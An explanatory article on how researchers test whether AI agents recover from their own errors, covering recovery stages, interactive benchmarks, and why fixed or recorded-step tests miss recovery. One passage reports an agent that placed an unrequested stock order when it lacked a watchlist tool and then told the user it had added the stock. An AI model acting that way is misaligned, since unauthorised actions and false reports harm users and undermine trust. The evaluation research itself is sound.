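# Testing whether AI agents recover from errors: why it takes multi-step interactive environments

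## What an agent test consists of, and what recovering from an error means

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Commercial agents now browse the web, manage files, write and run code and operate desktop programs for users. Such work takes many steps, and agents get some of them wrong, for example by opening the wrong record, misreading a page or typing into the wrong box. People make the same mistakes and often correct them before anyone else notices. A test can measure whether an agent does the same only if the mistake changes something that the agent then has to deal with.

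Suppose an agent answers support messages for a phone company. A customer abroad, whose account has two lines, writes that her phone has no mobile data. The agent looks up the account, sees that roaming is off, and calls a tool named enable_roaming with the number of the wrong line. The tool returns a success message, but roaming is now on for a phone lying at home, and the customer still has no data. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) uses this example to show that when an agent makes a mistake, the tool's reply usually doesn't reveal it.

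### The agent loop

The customer database, the phones and the tools that read and change them make up the environment, the software world that an agent acts on. The scaffold is the software that connects the model to the environment. It passes observations to the model, runs the model's tool calls and manages its memory. In each turn of the loop, the model receives the goal and the latest observation and chooses an action. The scaffold executes the action, which changes the state of the environment, and returns a new observation to the model.

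The full record of a run is its trajectory. In the notation of Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, slightly adapted, o₀ is the first observation, and rᵢ, aᵢ and oᵢ are the agent's reasoning, its action and the resulting observation at step i. The trajectory up to step t is then

hₜ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

and the agent draws its next action from a policy π, a set of probabilities over possible actions that depends on the goal g and on everything recorded so far:

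aₜ₊₁ ∼ π( · | g, hₜ)

The environment has its own state s. Each action changes the state from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ₊₁), where T stands for the environment's rules. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) describes computer use this way, as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives o and never the whole of s. In the roaming case, s contains the settings of both lines, while o is a short text reporting success.

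A wrong action's effect therefore stays in s until a later action changes it, and the action itself stays in hₜ, where it influences every later choice.

An agent's policy depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a recovery score measures the two together. The scaffold's effect can be large. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work through a command line, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 80 software-engineering tasks in three scaffolds. It solved 58.75% of the tasks in the weakest scaffold and 76.25% in the strongest.

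### Faults, errors and failed tasks

A fault is a problem outside the agent, such as a tool that stops working or a confirmation that is lost before it reaches the agent. An error is a wrong action or belief of the agent, or the wrong state it leaves behind. A task fails if the agent has not met the goal when the run ends.

Faults, errors and task failures don't always occur together. If the account lookup times out and the agent tries again, there was a fault but no error. When the agent enabled roaming on the wrong line, it made an error without a fault, since every tool worked. Now suppose the customer complains, and the agent enables roaming on the right line as well and closes the conversation. Her data works, so the task has succeeded, but the error remains because roaming is still on for the other line. Dokme and colleagues found real cases like this, including runs that passed their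 task's tests while a duplicate payment remained on the account.

Researchers define "error" differently. Duan and colleagues include misread requirements, wrong tool calls, unsupported assumptions and repeated actions that stall progress. Dokme and colleagues start with changes of state that a program can identify as departures from the task's reference solution. They then review the doubtful ones, because a departure may be a valid alternative. They judge each action by the request, the policy and the information the agent had at the time, so an agent that enabled roaming on a number the customer had mistyped would not be at fault. A misplaced click that the agent corrects two steps later is an error under Duan and colleagues' broader definition but may not count as one under Dokme and colleagues' definition.

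If the agent had passed a line number that does not exist, the tool would have announced the error by returning an error message. A command line announces many errors through exit codes, logs and stack traces (the printed record of where a program crashed). A silent error produces no error message, so the agent must find it by checking. The roaming agent could look up the line it has just changed and compare it with the number the customer is using, or ask her to look at her phone. Test builders can easily create announced errors by breaking a tool, and many do. A recovery rate measured on broken tools may not carry over to mistakes that return a success message.

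### The stages of recovery

To recover fully, the agent that turned on roaming for the wrong line first has to notice that something is wrong, which may happen only when the customer writes again. It then has to trace the problem to its own earlier action, even though a defective phone would explain the complaint just as well. Next, it has to undo the error by turning roaming off on the wrong line, and then finish the original task by turning it on for the right one. It should also tell the customer what happened, because it changed a line she hadn't asked about.

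Bin and colleagues list verifying progress and recovering from errors as separate competences of a terminal agent, but point out that recovery depends on verification. An agent that never looks at the result of an apparently successful call won't notice a silent error, so it can't begin to repair it, however good it is at repairs.

Duan and colleagues mark up to three points for each error in a trajectory: when it begins, when the agent recognises it, and when the agent recovers. In one of their web runs, the agent meant to fill in the departure field on an airline's site but selected the browser's address bar at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 but was not back on the airline's site until step 8. The recognition point can also be missing. They describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages after it has the evidence to decide, and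 then picks the right product. That ends the unproductive loop, but nothing in the record indicates that the agent saw it as a mistake. They count both cases as self-recovery, meaning that the agent recovers by continuing to work without outside help. The term covers only the local error, so an agent can self-recover and still fail the task.

Dokme and colleagues divide the later stages more finely. Correction means undoing the specific damage an error did, whether or not the agent then finishes the task. Complete recovery requires the agent to correct the error, harm nothing else and finish the task. If there is a user, the agent must also meet the user's goal, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error, either before or after the repair. Dokme and colleagues don't require the agent to ask permission first, since they see the correction as only restoring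 the user's own state. Not everyone will accept that for changes to a customer's account, and they also publish a stricter count in which the agent must disclose the error and get the user's agreement before the repair.

Some errors cannot be fully undone. In one run, a user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it placed an order for one share and told the user that it had added the stock. The trading software can cancel an order but cannot delete one, so the order book could not return to its earlier state. The agent could still have cancelled the order and told the user what it had done. If the test's designers overlook the fact that orders cannot be deleted, the test will penalize every later agent for missing a fix that does not exist.

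### The parts of an interactive test

An interactive test starts from a prepared state. OSWorld (Xie and colleagues), a benchmark of desktop tasks, loads a snapshot, which is a stored copy of a whole computer, into a virtual machine, then downloads files and opens programs so that the agent begins in the middle of somebody's work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer service benchmark, builds its telecom tasks from small functions. One function creates a problem, for example by switching on airplane mode. Another solves it, and a third checks that the phone has service again. Before each task is used, a program confirms that the solution works and has no unnecessary parts.

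The tools have to work, so that a call can change the environment's state. To recover from an error, the agent needs tools that read the state as well as tools that change it. The telecom agent in τ²-bench has seven read tools and six write tools. It needs to read a line's settings to find the roaming error and reverse them to fix it.

Every run has a step limit. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their 2024 experiments, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, allows up to 500. The limit matters more for recovery than for most other abilities because finding and undoing a mistake takes extra steps. If the limit is tight, an agent that recovers slowly can run out of steps and fail the task.

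After each run, the test resets the environment from a snapshot or a fresh copy so that damage from one run does not affect the next. Researchers can also rebuild the state at a chosen step of an old run by replaying its recorded actions up to that step. Replaying to a point after an error lets them create a checkpoint, a saved state and history from which any agent can continue. To check that the state was restored exactly, Dokme and colleagues compare tool outputs, database values and digital fingerprints of the state before they let a model act. They skipped 15 τ²-bench candidates that failed this check. Replay can fail to restore the state when a command depends on something outside the record, such as the network.

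The last part is the checker, a program that reads the final state and determines whether the agent succeeded. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions for OSWorld. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, the checker searches the browser's cookies for any from Amazon. A checker covers only what its author programmed it to check. If it tests only whether the customer's data works, it would pass the roaming agent even if the wrong line were still open.

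### The standard environments

Most studies of recovery borrow their tasks from a small stock of existing benchmarks.

**Terminal-Bench** gives the agent a command line. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task comes with an instruction, an isolated software container, a test suite that checks the result and a reference solution. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains that the benchmark's own scaffold enters commands in a single terminal session that persists through the run. The effects of a bad command therefore stay in place.

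**OSWorld** has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, which the agent sees through screenshots and operates by mouse and keyboard. The best agent that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed about 72%. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several newer models have scored above the human level on the version called OSWorld-Verified.

OSWorld 2.0 replaces these short tasks with 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Emails and chat messages can arrive mid-task and change what the agent should do, and a simulated user with limited knowledge answers the agent's questions. At its release in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents used less than 7% of their budget to detect and repair their own errors.

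In **AppWorld**, the agent completes tasks in personal applications, such as payment apps, by writing code that calls their APIs. Executable tests then check what changed in the database. According to a comparison by Dokme and colleagues, these tests fully cover unwanted side effects, while those of τ²-bench and BFCL partly cover them.

**BFCL multi-turn** is part of *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which measures whether models call software functions correctly. The user's requests follow a fixed script, and the agent responds with calls that change a persistent state. A checker inspects that state turn by turn.

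**τ²-bench** contains 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. In each task, the agent must follow a company policy while talking to a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer. In the telecom tasks, the customer has 30 tools of its own for reading and changing a mock phone. If the customer switches off airplane mode at the agent's request, the phone's state changes, and the customer's next report depends on that state.

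**WebShop** (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives an instruction, searches, opens product pages, and buys a product. It can go back and recover from mistakes before it buys, but the purchase ends the run, so it cannot recover from buying the wrong product.

For **Mind2Web**, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people doing 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites and stored the pages. Unlike the tests above, it gives the model one stored page and the correct history, has it predict the next action, and scores each step separately. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a live counterpart, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites.

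### Why several routes to success must count

Older datasets of computer use came without a working environment, and their scorers compared the agent's actions with one recorded solution. Xie and colleagues object that this penalises correct alternatives. The objection is much stronger for recovery, because a run in which the agent makes a mistake and undoes it contains at least two actions, the mistake and its reversal, that a clean recorded solution does not have. A scorer that requires the recorded sequence must mark every such run as a failure, even if the result is good.

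Reading the result avoids this. In WebShop the instruction grew out of one particular product, but the agent need not find that product. Its reward is

r = r_type × (matched attributes + matched options + p) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

where p is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if not, and r_type lowers the reward for an item of an obviously different type. Suppose the customer wants a waterproof sneaker with a soft sole, in black and blue, for less than 90 dollars. That makes two attributes, one option and a price. A sneaker that fits in everything but price earns 3/4, and any sneaker that fits in every respect earns the full reward, by whatever path the agent reached it.

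*OSWorld 2.0* applies the same idea to long tasks. Its checkers test the final state against an average of 27 conditions per task and ignore the order in which the agent met them. The risk of allowing any approach is that a loose condition lets wrong results pass. If a task calls for the shortest walking route and the checker looks only at the waypoints, a driving route passes. The builders therefore searched their tasks for undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures. For single errors, Duan and colleagues similarly count a valid alternative path as recovery, even if the agent never returns to the point where it went wrong.

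### How far the agent shapes what it sees

These tests differ most in how much of the model's next input depends on what it just did. The table lists them from the least dependence to the most.

| Kind of test | What the model sees after it acts | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed question set | Nothing that depends on its answer | Any list of questions with reference answers |
| Recorded-step test | The next stored page, with the correct history filled in | Mind2Web |
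| Scripted conversation | Real results from its tools, but user messages written in advance | BFCL multi-turn |
| Live environment | The results of its own actions throughout | Terminal-Bench, OSWorld, AppWorld, WebShop |
| Live environment with a user | The results of its own actions, and replies to its own messages | τ²-bench, OSWorld 2.0 |

The roaming mistake would play out differently in each kind of test. In a fixed question set, the agent would name the wrong line, lose a mark and go on to an unrelated question. A recorded-step test would also mark the call as wrong, but would then present the next step as though the agent had chosen the right line, so there would be nothing to repair. In a scripted conversation, roaming would actually be turned on for the wrong line and the agent could discover this by checking, but the customer's next message would be the same whatever had happened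 to her phone. In a live environment without a user, the agent would have only its own checks to find the mistake, and could continue until it reached the step limit. In τ²-bench, the customer can write back that she still has no data, look at her phone's status bar if the agent asks, and respond to the agent's explanation.

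## Why fixed questions and recorded steps miss recovery

To recover from a mistake, an agent has to respond to what the mistake changed. A fixed question set gives it no chance to do this, because the next question is the same whatever it answers. The agent therefore gets no evidence of its mistake and has nothing to repair.

A written question about an error can test whether a model knows the procedure for fixing it, but not whether the model would notice the error. A model asked "You have enabled roaming on the wrong line. What should you do?" already knows what went wrong. Working that out was the hard part of the roaming case, where the agent had only a success message.

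### Asking the model to look again

The simplest way to add a second step to a fixed question is to ask the model to review its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues tried this on reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models of that time struggled to improve their answers, and sometimes scored lower after the review because they changed right answers to wrong ones.

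Later results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested self-correction on commonsense reasoning, mathematics and code generation, and found that it can improve accuracy. The methods tested included some that use outside feedback and some that fine-tune the model.

Neither result is strong evidence about whether agents recover from errors. In the 2023 finding, models reviewed their answers without feedback, so they had no more information than when they wrote them. An agent can look up the line it has just changed or ask the customer what her phone shows, so it may recover where those models didn't. In the later result, models were told to review their work, which doesn't show that an agent will decide for itself that a review is needed.

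### Histories the agent did not produce

Recorded-step tests look more realistic than fixed questions because they have a sequence of steps, but the source of the history given to the model at each step is a problem. In Mind2Web, that history comes from the people who demonstrated the tasks.

Let q(g, h) be the probability that the agent's next action is a good one, given the goal g and the history h. A recorded-step test estimates

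R = the average of q(g, h) over histories from the recordings

while the agent's behaviour in use depends on

L = the average of q(g, h) over histories from the agent's own runs

The agent is the same in both lines. To see what the change of histories does, suppose that in the agent's own runs a share e of the steps come after an error that it hasn't yet corrected. Write q₁ for the average of q on those steps and q₀ for the average on all the others. Then

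L = (1 − e) × q₀ + e × q₁

If the recordings contain no mistakes, R at best estimates q₀. It does not include q₁, the term that reflects recovery, and collecting more recordings of the same kind won't change that.

An invented example shows how a recorded-step test can mislead. Agent A picks a good action on 95% of clean steps but on only 10% of steps after an error. Agent B does so on 93% and 80% respectively. A scores two points higher on the recorded-step test, which has only clean steps. If a fifth of the steps in live runs come after an uncorrected error, A's average falls to 78% and B's only to about 90%. In practice B's lead would be larger, because it repairs most of its errors and so would spend fewer steps than A in a damaged state. Errors that build on one another over a long task would widen the gap further.

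A recorded-step test can also penalize a model for checking its work, a habit that recovery from silent errors depends on. In the roaming case, the recording might show a skilled operator looking up the account, turning on roaming for the right line and then telling the customer to try again. A careful model might read the line's settings back before writing to the customer, to make sure the change took effect. The recording has a message at that point, so the scorer marks the lookup wrong. In a live run, the same lookup would reveal a roaming change on the wrong line.

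Even a recording with a mistake in it would differ from the agent's own run. When an agent makes an error, its history usually also contains the reasoning behind it, such as its conclusion that the first line on the account is the one abroad. That conclusion stays in the model's context at every later step. A history written by somebody else contains the wrong call but probably not the model's own argument for it.

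### What happened when researchers ran both tests

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested web agents on Mind2Web's stored pages and then on live websites. One agent used FLAN-T5-XL, a small model they had fine-tuned on Mind2Web's training recordings. It got 53.5% of the recorded steps right for new tasks on familiar sites, 41.1% on unfamiliar sites and 38.9% in unfamiliar domains. GPT-4, which saw only a few examples in its prompt, got fewer of the recorded steps right. But on the live sites it completed 13.3% of whole tasks, compared with 8.9% for FLAN-T5-XL.

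Both agents are long obsolete, and since both failed most of their tasks, the 4.4-point gap between them is weak evidence about which was better. In a more informative test, Zheng and colleagues also had people convert the actions described by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads screenshots, into clicks, so that a misplaced click could not spoil a good plan. With this help, GPT-4V got 61.9% of recorded steps right on familiar sites, where a task takes 7.6 actions on average. If success on each step were independent of the others, it would match a whole recording of that length less than 3% of the time. On live sites, with the same kind of help, it completed 51.1% of the tasks.

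That calculation is rough, since steps in a task aren't independent and the live tasks may not have been equally hard, but no plausible adjustment would close such a large gap. Many of the steps that the recorded test counted as wrong therefore can't have prevented the task from being completed. Zheng and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to tasks often having several workable plans, and they consider the live result a better guide to a model's true performance. They chose not to report whole-task success on the recordings, because a measure that requires every step to match leaves no room for exploration or error correction.

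So recorded steps can understate what an agent can do. Some of the successful live runs will have followed a different but correct route from the start, and others will have gone wrong and recovered. The published success rates do not separate the two, so it is hard to tell how much of the understatement has to do with recovery. The live runs also lack mistakes that would have cost somebody money, because Zheng and colleagues left out tasks that need a login and watched the agents so that they could stop harmful actions such as placing an order.

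In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the same pair of tests for popular Chinese phone apps. In the offline test, the agent predicts actions that human annotators recorded, and it is scored on the share of single steps and the share of whole tasks it gets right. In the live test, it operates real Android devices over the cloud. Several vision-language models grade the entire run, and the final score is the average of their grades. Because the scoring method differs as well as the setting, a higher live score would not by itself show that the agent had recovered from an error. A model grading a whole run may accept a detour that a comparison with recorded actions would reject, and it may also wrongly pass a run that only looks finished.

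Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 87 agents and 33 datasets in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*. They recommend making success on whole tasks, measured in a standard way, the norm for comparing agents.

### The same tasks turned into questions

Fixed tests can also err in the other direction. The clearest evidence comes from *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a home and workplace where an assistant model guides a person wearing smart glasses. The assistant sees what the person sees and can only talk. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the person and moves through the rooms following the guidance, and a program checks at the end whether the right objects are in the right places. The simulated person completed all 120 tasks with perfect guidance and none without guidance, so the result depends on the assistant.

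Wang and colleagues then made a static version of the same 120 tasks. They kept the scenes and the first-person footage, stopped each episode just before the assistant had to answer, and attached one short question. In one interactive task, the assistant has to help the person find two bottles of coconut milk and bring them to a tray. In the static version, it has to say where the bottles are. A judge model compared each answer with a reference and accepted any wording that gave the same key facts.

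They gave the static version to eight models. The averages below weight the six task categories equally, as each has 20 tasks.

| Model | Static questions | Interactive tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 58.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 20.0% |
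| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 28.3% |

Every model scored 11 to 31 points higher on the questions than on the interactive tasks, and the ranking changed too. Claude Opus 5 was fifth on the questions and second on the interactive tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 came last on the questions by more than 11 points, but it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna when it had to guide the person through the task.

The gap varies a lot between categories. In Decision tasks, where the assistant mostly judges a single scene, the eight models averaged 65% on the questions and 61% on the interactive version. One such task is to work out the total of a milk order from a price sheet, and the total is the same whether or not anyone acts on the answer. In Guidance tasks, where the assistant leads the person through a job step by step, the models averaged 44% on the questions and 12.5% on the interactive version.

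Prevention tasks, in which the assistant has to speak up when a person is about to make a mistake, had the widest gap, 67.5% against 28%. In one, the person says that the bread dough is ready and will go straight into the oven, although it still needs a cut across the top. The static question is whether the assistant should interrupt, so the model is already given that possibility and only has to find the reason. In the interactive version, the assistant gets no such question. It has to notice the problem by itself while the person moves around and talks, and it is also penalized for interrupting at the wrong time. An agent that has made a silent error is in much the same position, because nobody tells it when to look.

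The 24-point average gap between the two versions doesn't measure recovery, because an interactive task needs many correct steps where the question needs one, and the scoring differs as well. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the static version did remove any chance to act, check the result or recover from an error. Models passed many tasks only as questions and many others only interactively. Claude Fable 5.1 did better on interactive Decision tasks (85%) than on the matching questions (70%). One likely reason is that assistants in the interactive version could ask for what they were missing. Some told the person to turn over a package to show its label, or to walk around the room to give a better view.

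### Errors planted in a recorded history

One compromise between a clean recording and a live environment is to plant an error in a recorded history and ask the model what to do next. The model then has a mistake to respond to, which ordinary recorded steps lack, and the test's builder doesn't need to keep a working environment running.

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) built *CRITICTOOL* from correct runs collected from two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL and T-Eval. They cut each run off at a random step k and inserted either a mistake by the agent, such as a wrong tool or parameter, or a fault such as a timeout. GPT-4o generated many of the mistakes by imitating errors they had seen models make. For each wrong call, they obtained a reply from stored results, from the real tool or, if neither was available, from GPT-4o simulating the tool. The model under test then had to produce step k + 1,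 and the scorer compared it with a reference. Some of the histories contained no error, so a model that reported errors where there were none would lose marks.

GPT-4o had the best overall score, 69 out of 100. It scored 79 for detecting whether the previous step was wrong, 86 for then choosing the right tool and 80 for the right arguments. After a fault, it scored only 21 for retrying the failed call but 92 for not repeating the call endlessly. Huang and colleagues also found that a wrong tool with valid parameters was especially hard to spot, because the error is silent. Models often ignored such errors, or made the right call next without identifying the earlier one as wrong. That is enough when the task is to fetch information, but in the roaming case it would leave the wrong line switched on.

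Before building the test, Huang and colleagues measured how often models recovered from errors they made while working through four existing benchmarks. GPT-4o recovered in 17% to 54% of cases, depending on the benchmark, which is well below its scores for repairing planted mistakes. The comparison is loose because the tasks and scoring differ, but there is good reason to expect a gap in this direction. A model's own errors are the ones it failed to foresee, and it is likely to have trouble noticing them afterwards too. Errors planted at random steps are not selected for being hard for the model to notice.

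*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Its benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, has 968 annotated dialogues involving 88 tools, with errors planted on both the user's and the assistant's side. In one set-up, the model diagnoses errors in a dialogue between other parties. In the other, it has to detect and repair mistakes in its own earlier tool use. The 12 models tested reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's, and their performance dropped sharply when they moved from other parties' dialogues to their own. Part of the drop may come from having to repair errors as well as diagnose them in the second set-up. Even so, it suggests that a model that is good at finding errors in other agents' runs may be poor at finding them in its own.

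*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests more than a single next action. Its agents plan several tool calls at once, as a graph showing which calls depend on which. The benchmark has 10,626 cases, some with errors from real runs and some with errors that Guan and colleagues inserted from a list of 14 types. In the easier cases, the error happened in the previous round. In the harder ones, it has already affected later rounds, or several errors have accumulated. The model receives the damaged plan and the tool results, then writes a diagnosis and a new plan. Guan and colleagues score the result on 15 criteria in three groups, which cover the plan's structure, the diagnosis and the quality of the replanning. A judge model scores 13 of the criteria, and programs compute the other two, which are whether the plan can be parsed and how efficiently it finishes the task.

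GPT-5.2 had the highest diagnosis score on the easier cases, 82 out of 100, but scored only 41 for replanning. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model overall, scored 79 for diagnosis and 55 for replanning. A model can evidently understand what went wrong and still write a wasteful or incomplete new plan. Errors that produce no failure message were again the hardest to diagnose. GPT-4o mini scored 57 for diagnosing wrong parameters but 32 for diagnosing redundant calls, which run without error but achieve nothing.

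Guan and colleagues also let the new plan run on in simulated tools, so their test is not purely static. The efficiency criterion comes from this stage. It is

score = S × min(1, G / T)

where S is 1 if the agent finishes the task and 0 if not, G is the smallest number of rounds that would do, and T is the number the agent took. An agent that needs five rounds for a three-round job scores 0.6. All the models finished between 89% and 95% of the tasks, although none averaged as much as 70 on the full set of criteria. Guan and colleagues conclude that final success hides a lot of poor recovery. That may be right, but simulated tools may also be more forgiving than real ones, and they acknowledge that the simulation may not capture how real systems change while an agent works.

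Scores on planted errors depend heavily on how the builder sets up the test. In CRITICTOOL, Llama 3.1 8B scored 78 for choosing the right tool after a mistake and 69 for giving it the right arguments. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) introduces another test of planted tool-call failures, on which the same model repaired 0.7% of failures on the first attempt and 6.8% within five attempts. Neither test gives a general recovery rate for the model.

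It's also uncertain how much a correct diagnosis helps. *BenchTrace* (2026) has models answer questions about a failed run and then checks whether they avoid the failure later. Almost all of them detected that something had gone wrong, but this didn't predict whether they would avoid the failure. Models were significantly more likely to avoid it only when they also located it and diagnosed it correctly. Models that found the right step but misdiagnosed it did worse, perhaps because a confident wrong explanation is misleading.

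A test with a planted error usually checks only the model's first decision. If the model reads the roaming history and answers that it would turn roaming off on the line that was changed by mistake, it gets full marks. In a live run, it might then pass the wrong number again, or fix that line and forget the other one, and it would have to notice the new mistake too. To see whether it does, a test has to start the agent from a checkpoint and let it continue.

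### When a fixed test is good enough

Fixed tests are easy to run and give every model exactly the same input, so a difference in scores can't come from one agent reaching an easier situation. A stored page also stays the same from week to week, unlike a live website. Test builders can plant errors that would be rare in ordinary runs or too dangerous to allow on a real account. But building a good set takes more work than running it. Huang and colleagues checked the errors they generated by hand and kept only about 19% of them.

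There is some evidence that the scores carry over. Huang and colleagues found that models' results on CRITICTOOL broadly followed their overall accuracy on BFCL, but this is only moderate support because CRITICTOOL takes part of its material from BFCL and stronger models tend to do better on both. Training results are more persuasive. When Guan and colleagues used their criteria to train Qwen3-8B, its task completion on the easier cases rose from 91.8% to 94.3% and its efficiency score from 36.5 to 40.9. Neither measure depends on the judge model. The training method in *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* improved results on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where calls do change a persistent state.

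The defence holds best when the skill being tested ends with the answer, as in the Decision tasks, where questions and interaction gave nearly the same average. It also holds when a developer knows that an agent recovers badly and wants to find out which stage fails. A planted error can show that the agent diagnoses well but replans poorly, which a failed live run may not reveal. The defence doesn't hold for estimating how often an agent will recover in use, or for ranking agents by that ability, unless someone has first checked the fixed scores against live runs of the same agents.

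## How recovery changes success on long tasks

On a short task, recovery matters little because the agent will probably finish without a mistake. Over hundreds of steps, even a careful agent will make mistakes, and the result depends on how it handles them.

### A simple model

Suppose that an agent makes an error at each step with probability e, that the steps are independent, and that any error ruins the task. To succeed, the agent has to get all n steps right, so

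P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1% and n = 200, this gives about 13%.

Now suppose the agent repairs a share r of its errors, at no cost and before they do any harm. A step then ruins the task only if the agent makes an error and fails to repair it, which has probability e(1 − r). So

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, the chance that a step ruins the task falls from 1% to 0.1%, and success over 200 steps rises to 82%. Halving the error rate without any repair raises success to only 37%.

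| Error chance per step (e) | Share repaired (r) | Success over 5 steps | Success over 200 steps | Task length at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0% | 95% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 0% | 98% | 37% | 138 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 99.5% | 82% | 693 steps |
| 2% | 90% | 99% | 67% | 346 steps |

The last column is the formula solved for n, ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e(1 − r)). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the version without repair to show that a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Repair multiplies that length by about 1/(1 − r). Raising the recovery rate from 0 to 50% doubles the length, as does raising it from 90% to 95%, so each extra percentage point helps most when the agent already recovers well.

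A single-step test can estimate e but not r, because it ends before the agent could repair an error. The first and third agents in the table both have 99% single-step accuracy, yet one succeeds on 13% of the 200-step tasks and the other on 82%. The fourth agent has the lowest single-step accuracy but the second-highest success rate on these tasks.

An agent's success rate on whole tasks depends on both how often it makes errors and what share of them it repairs, so the success rate alone can't separate the two. An agent with e = 0.5% that repairs nothing has the same success rate at every task length as an agent with e = 1% that repairs half its errors. To tell them apart, researchers have to count errors and repairs within the runs.

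*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) gives a recent example of compounding. Agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, and a browser agent then runs 544 test plans, about 32 per product. The three strongest models pass up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds pass every plan. If plans failed independently, a 98% pass rate would mean that about 52% of builds pass every plan, so the failures probably cluster in certain builds.

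### Errors that lead to more errors

In the model, e stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task so simple that language models could fail only through careless execution. They gave each language model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when Qwen3-32B, the best in this experiment, answered without reasoning first, it had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns with no mistakes.

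Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length alone lowered accuracy. It fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they also got worse with more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled history with more errors.

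Self-conditioning affects success only for agents that can recover, because in the formula without repair the first error already ruins the task. Even after a successful repair, the wrong action stays in the agent's history, where it can make later errors more likely. Suppose the third agent in the table goes from a 1% to a 3% error rate after its first mistake, and still repairs nine errors in ten. Its success rate over 200 steps drops from 82% to 67%.

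Reasoning models seem much less vulnerable. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation, and the set-up removed the reasoning from earlier turns. The effect may therefore be small in current agents that reason before they act, though a scaffold that keeps old reasoning in the context could bring some of it back. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which protects them from a bad history but would prevent an agent from finding and undoing its mistakes.

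*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), by Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell, explains why practice at recovering matters so much. It studies a learner that copies an expert's actions, such as a program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings contain only situations the good driver got into. Once the program drifts towards the edge of the road, it has no examples to copy, and it may do badly for the rest of the drive.

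Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters, and T the number of steps in the task. At each step, the probability that the learner makes its first error is at most about ε, and that error can spoil all the remaining steps, up to T of them. Over the whole task, the expected number of bad steps is therefore at most εT². If ε is 1% and the learner can't recover, it spends an average of about 2 steps off course in a 20-step task and about 7 in a 40-step task. If it had learned to return within five steps, those averages would be at most 1 and 2, and this limit would grow in proportion to the length of the task.

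Ross and Bagnell, later with Geoffrey Gordon, showed that a learner can get close to this proportional growth if it trains on situations its own actions lead to, with an expert showing the right action in each. The task must also be one where an expert could recover from a single mistake with little loss. The squared growth is a worst case and doesn't predict how a particular language model will behave, but it does suggest that an agent trained only on clean demonstrations may have a low e and a low r. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own runs can give it practice at recovering, since those runs contain its mistakes.

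### Repairs that take time and damage that stays

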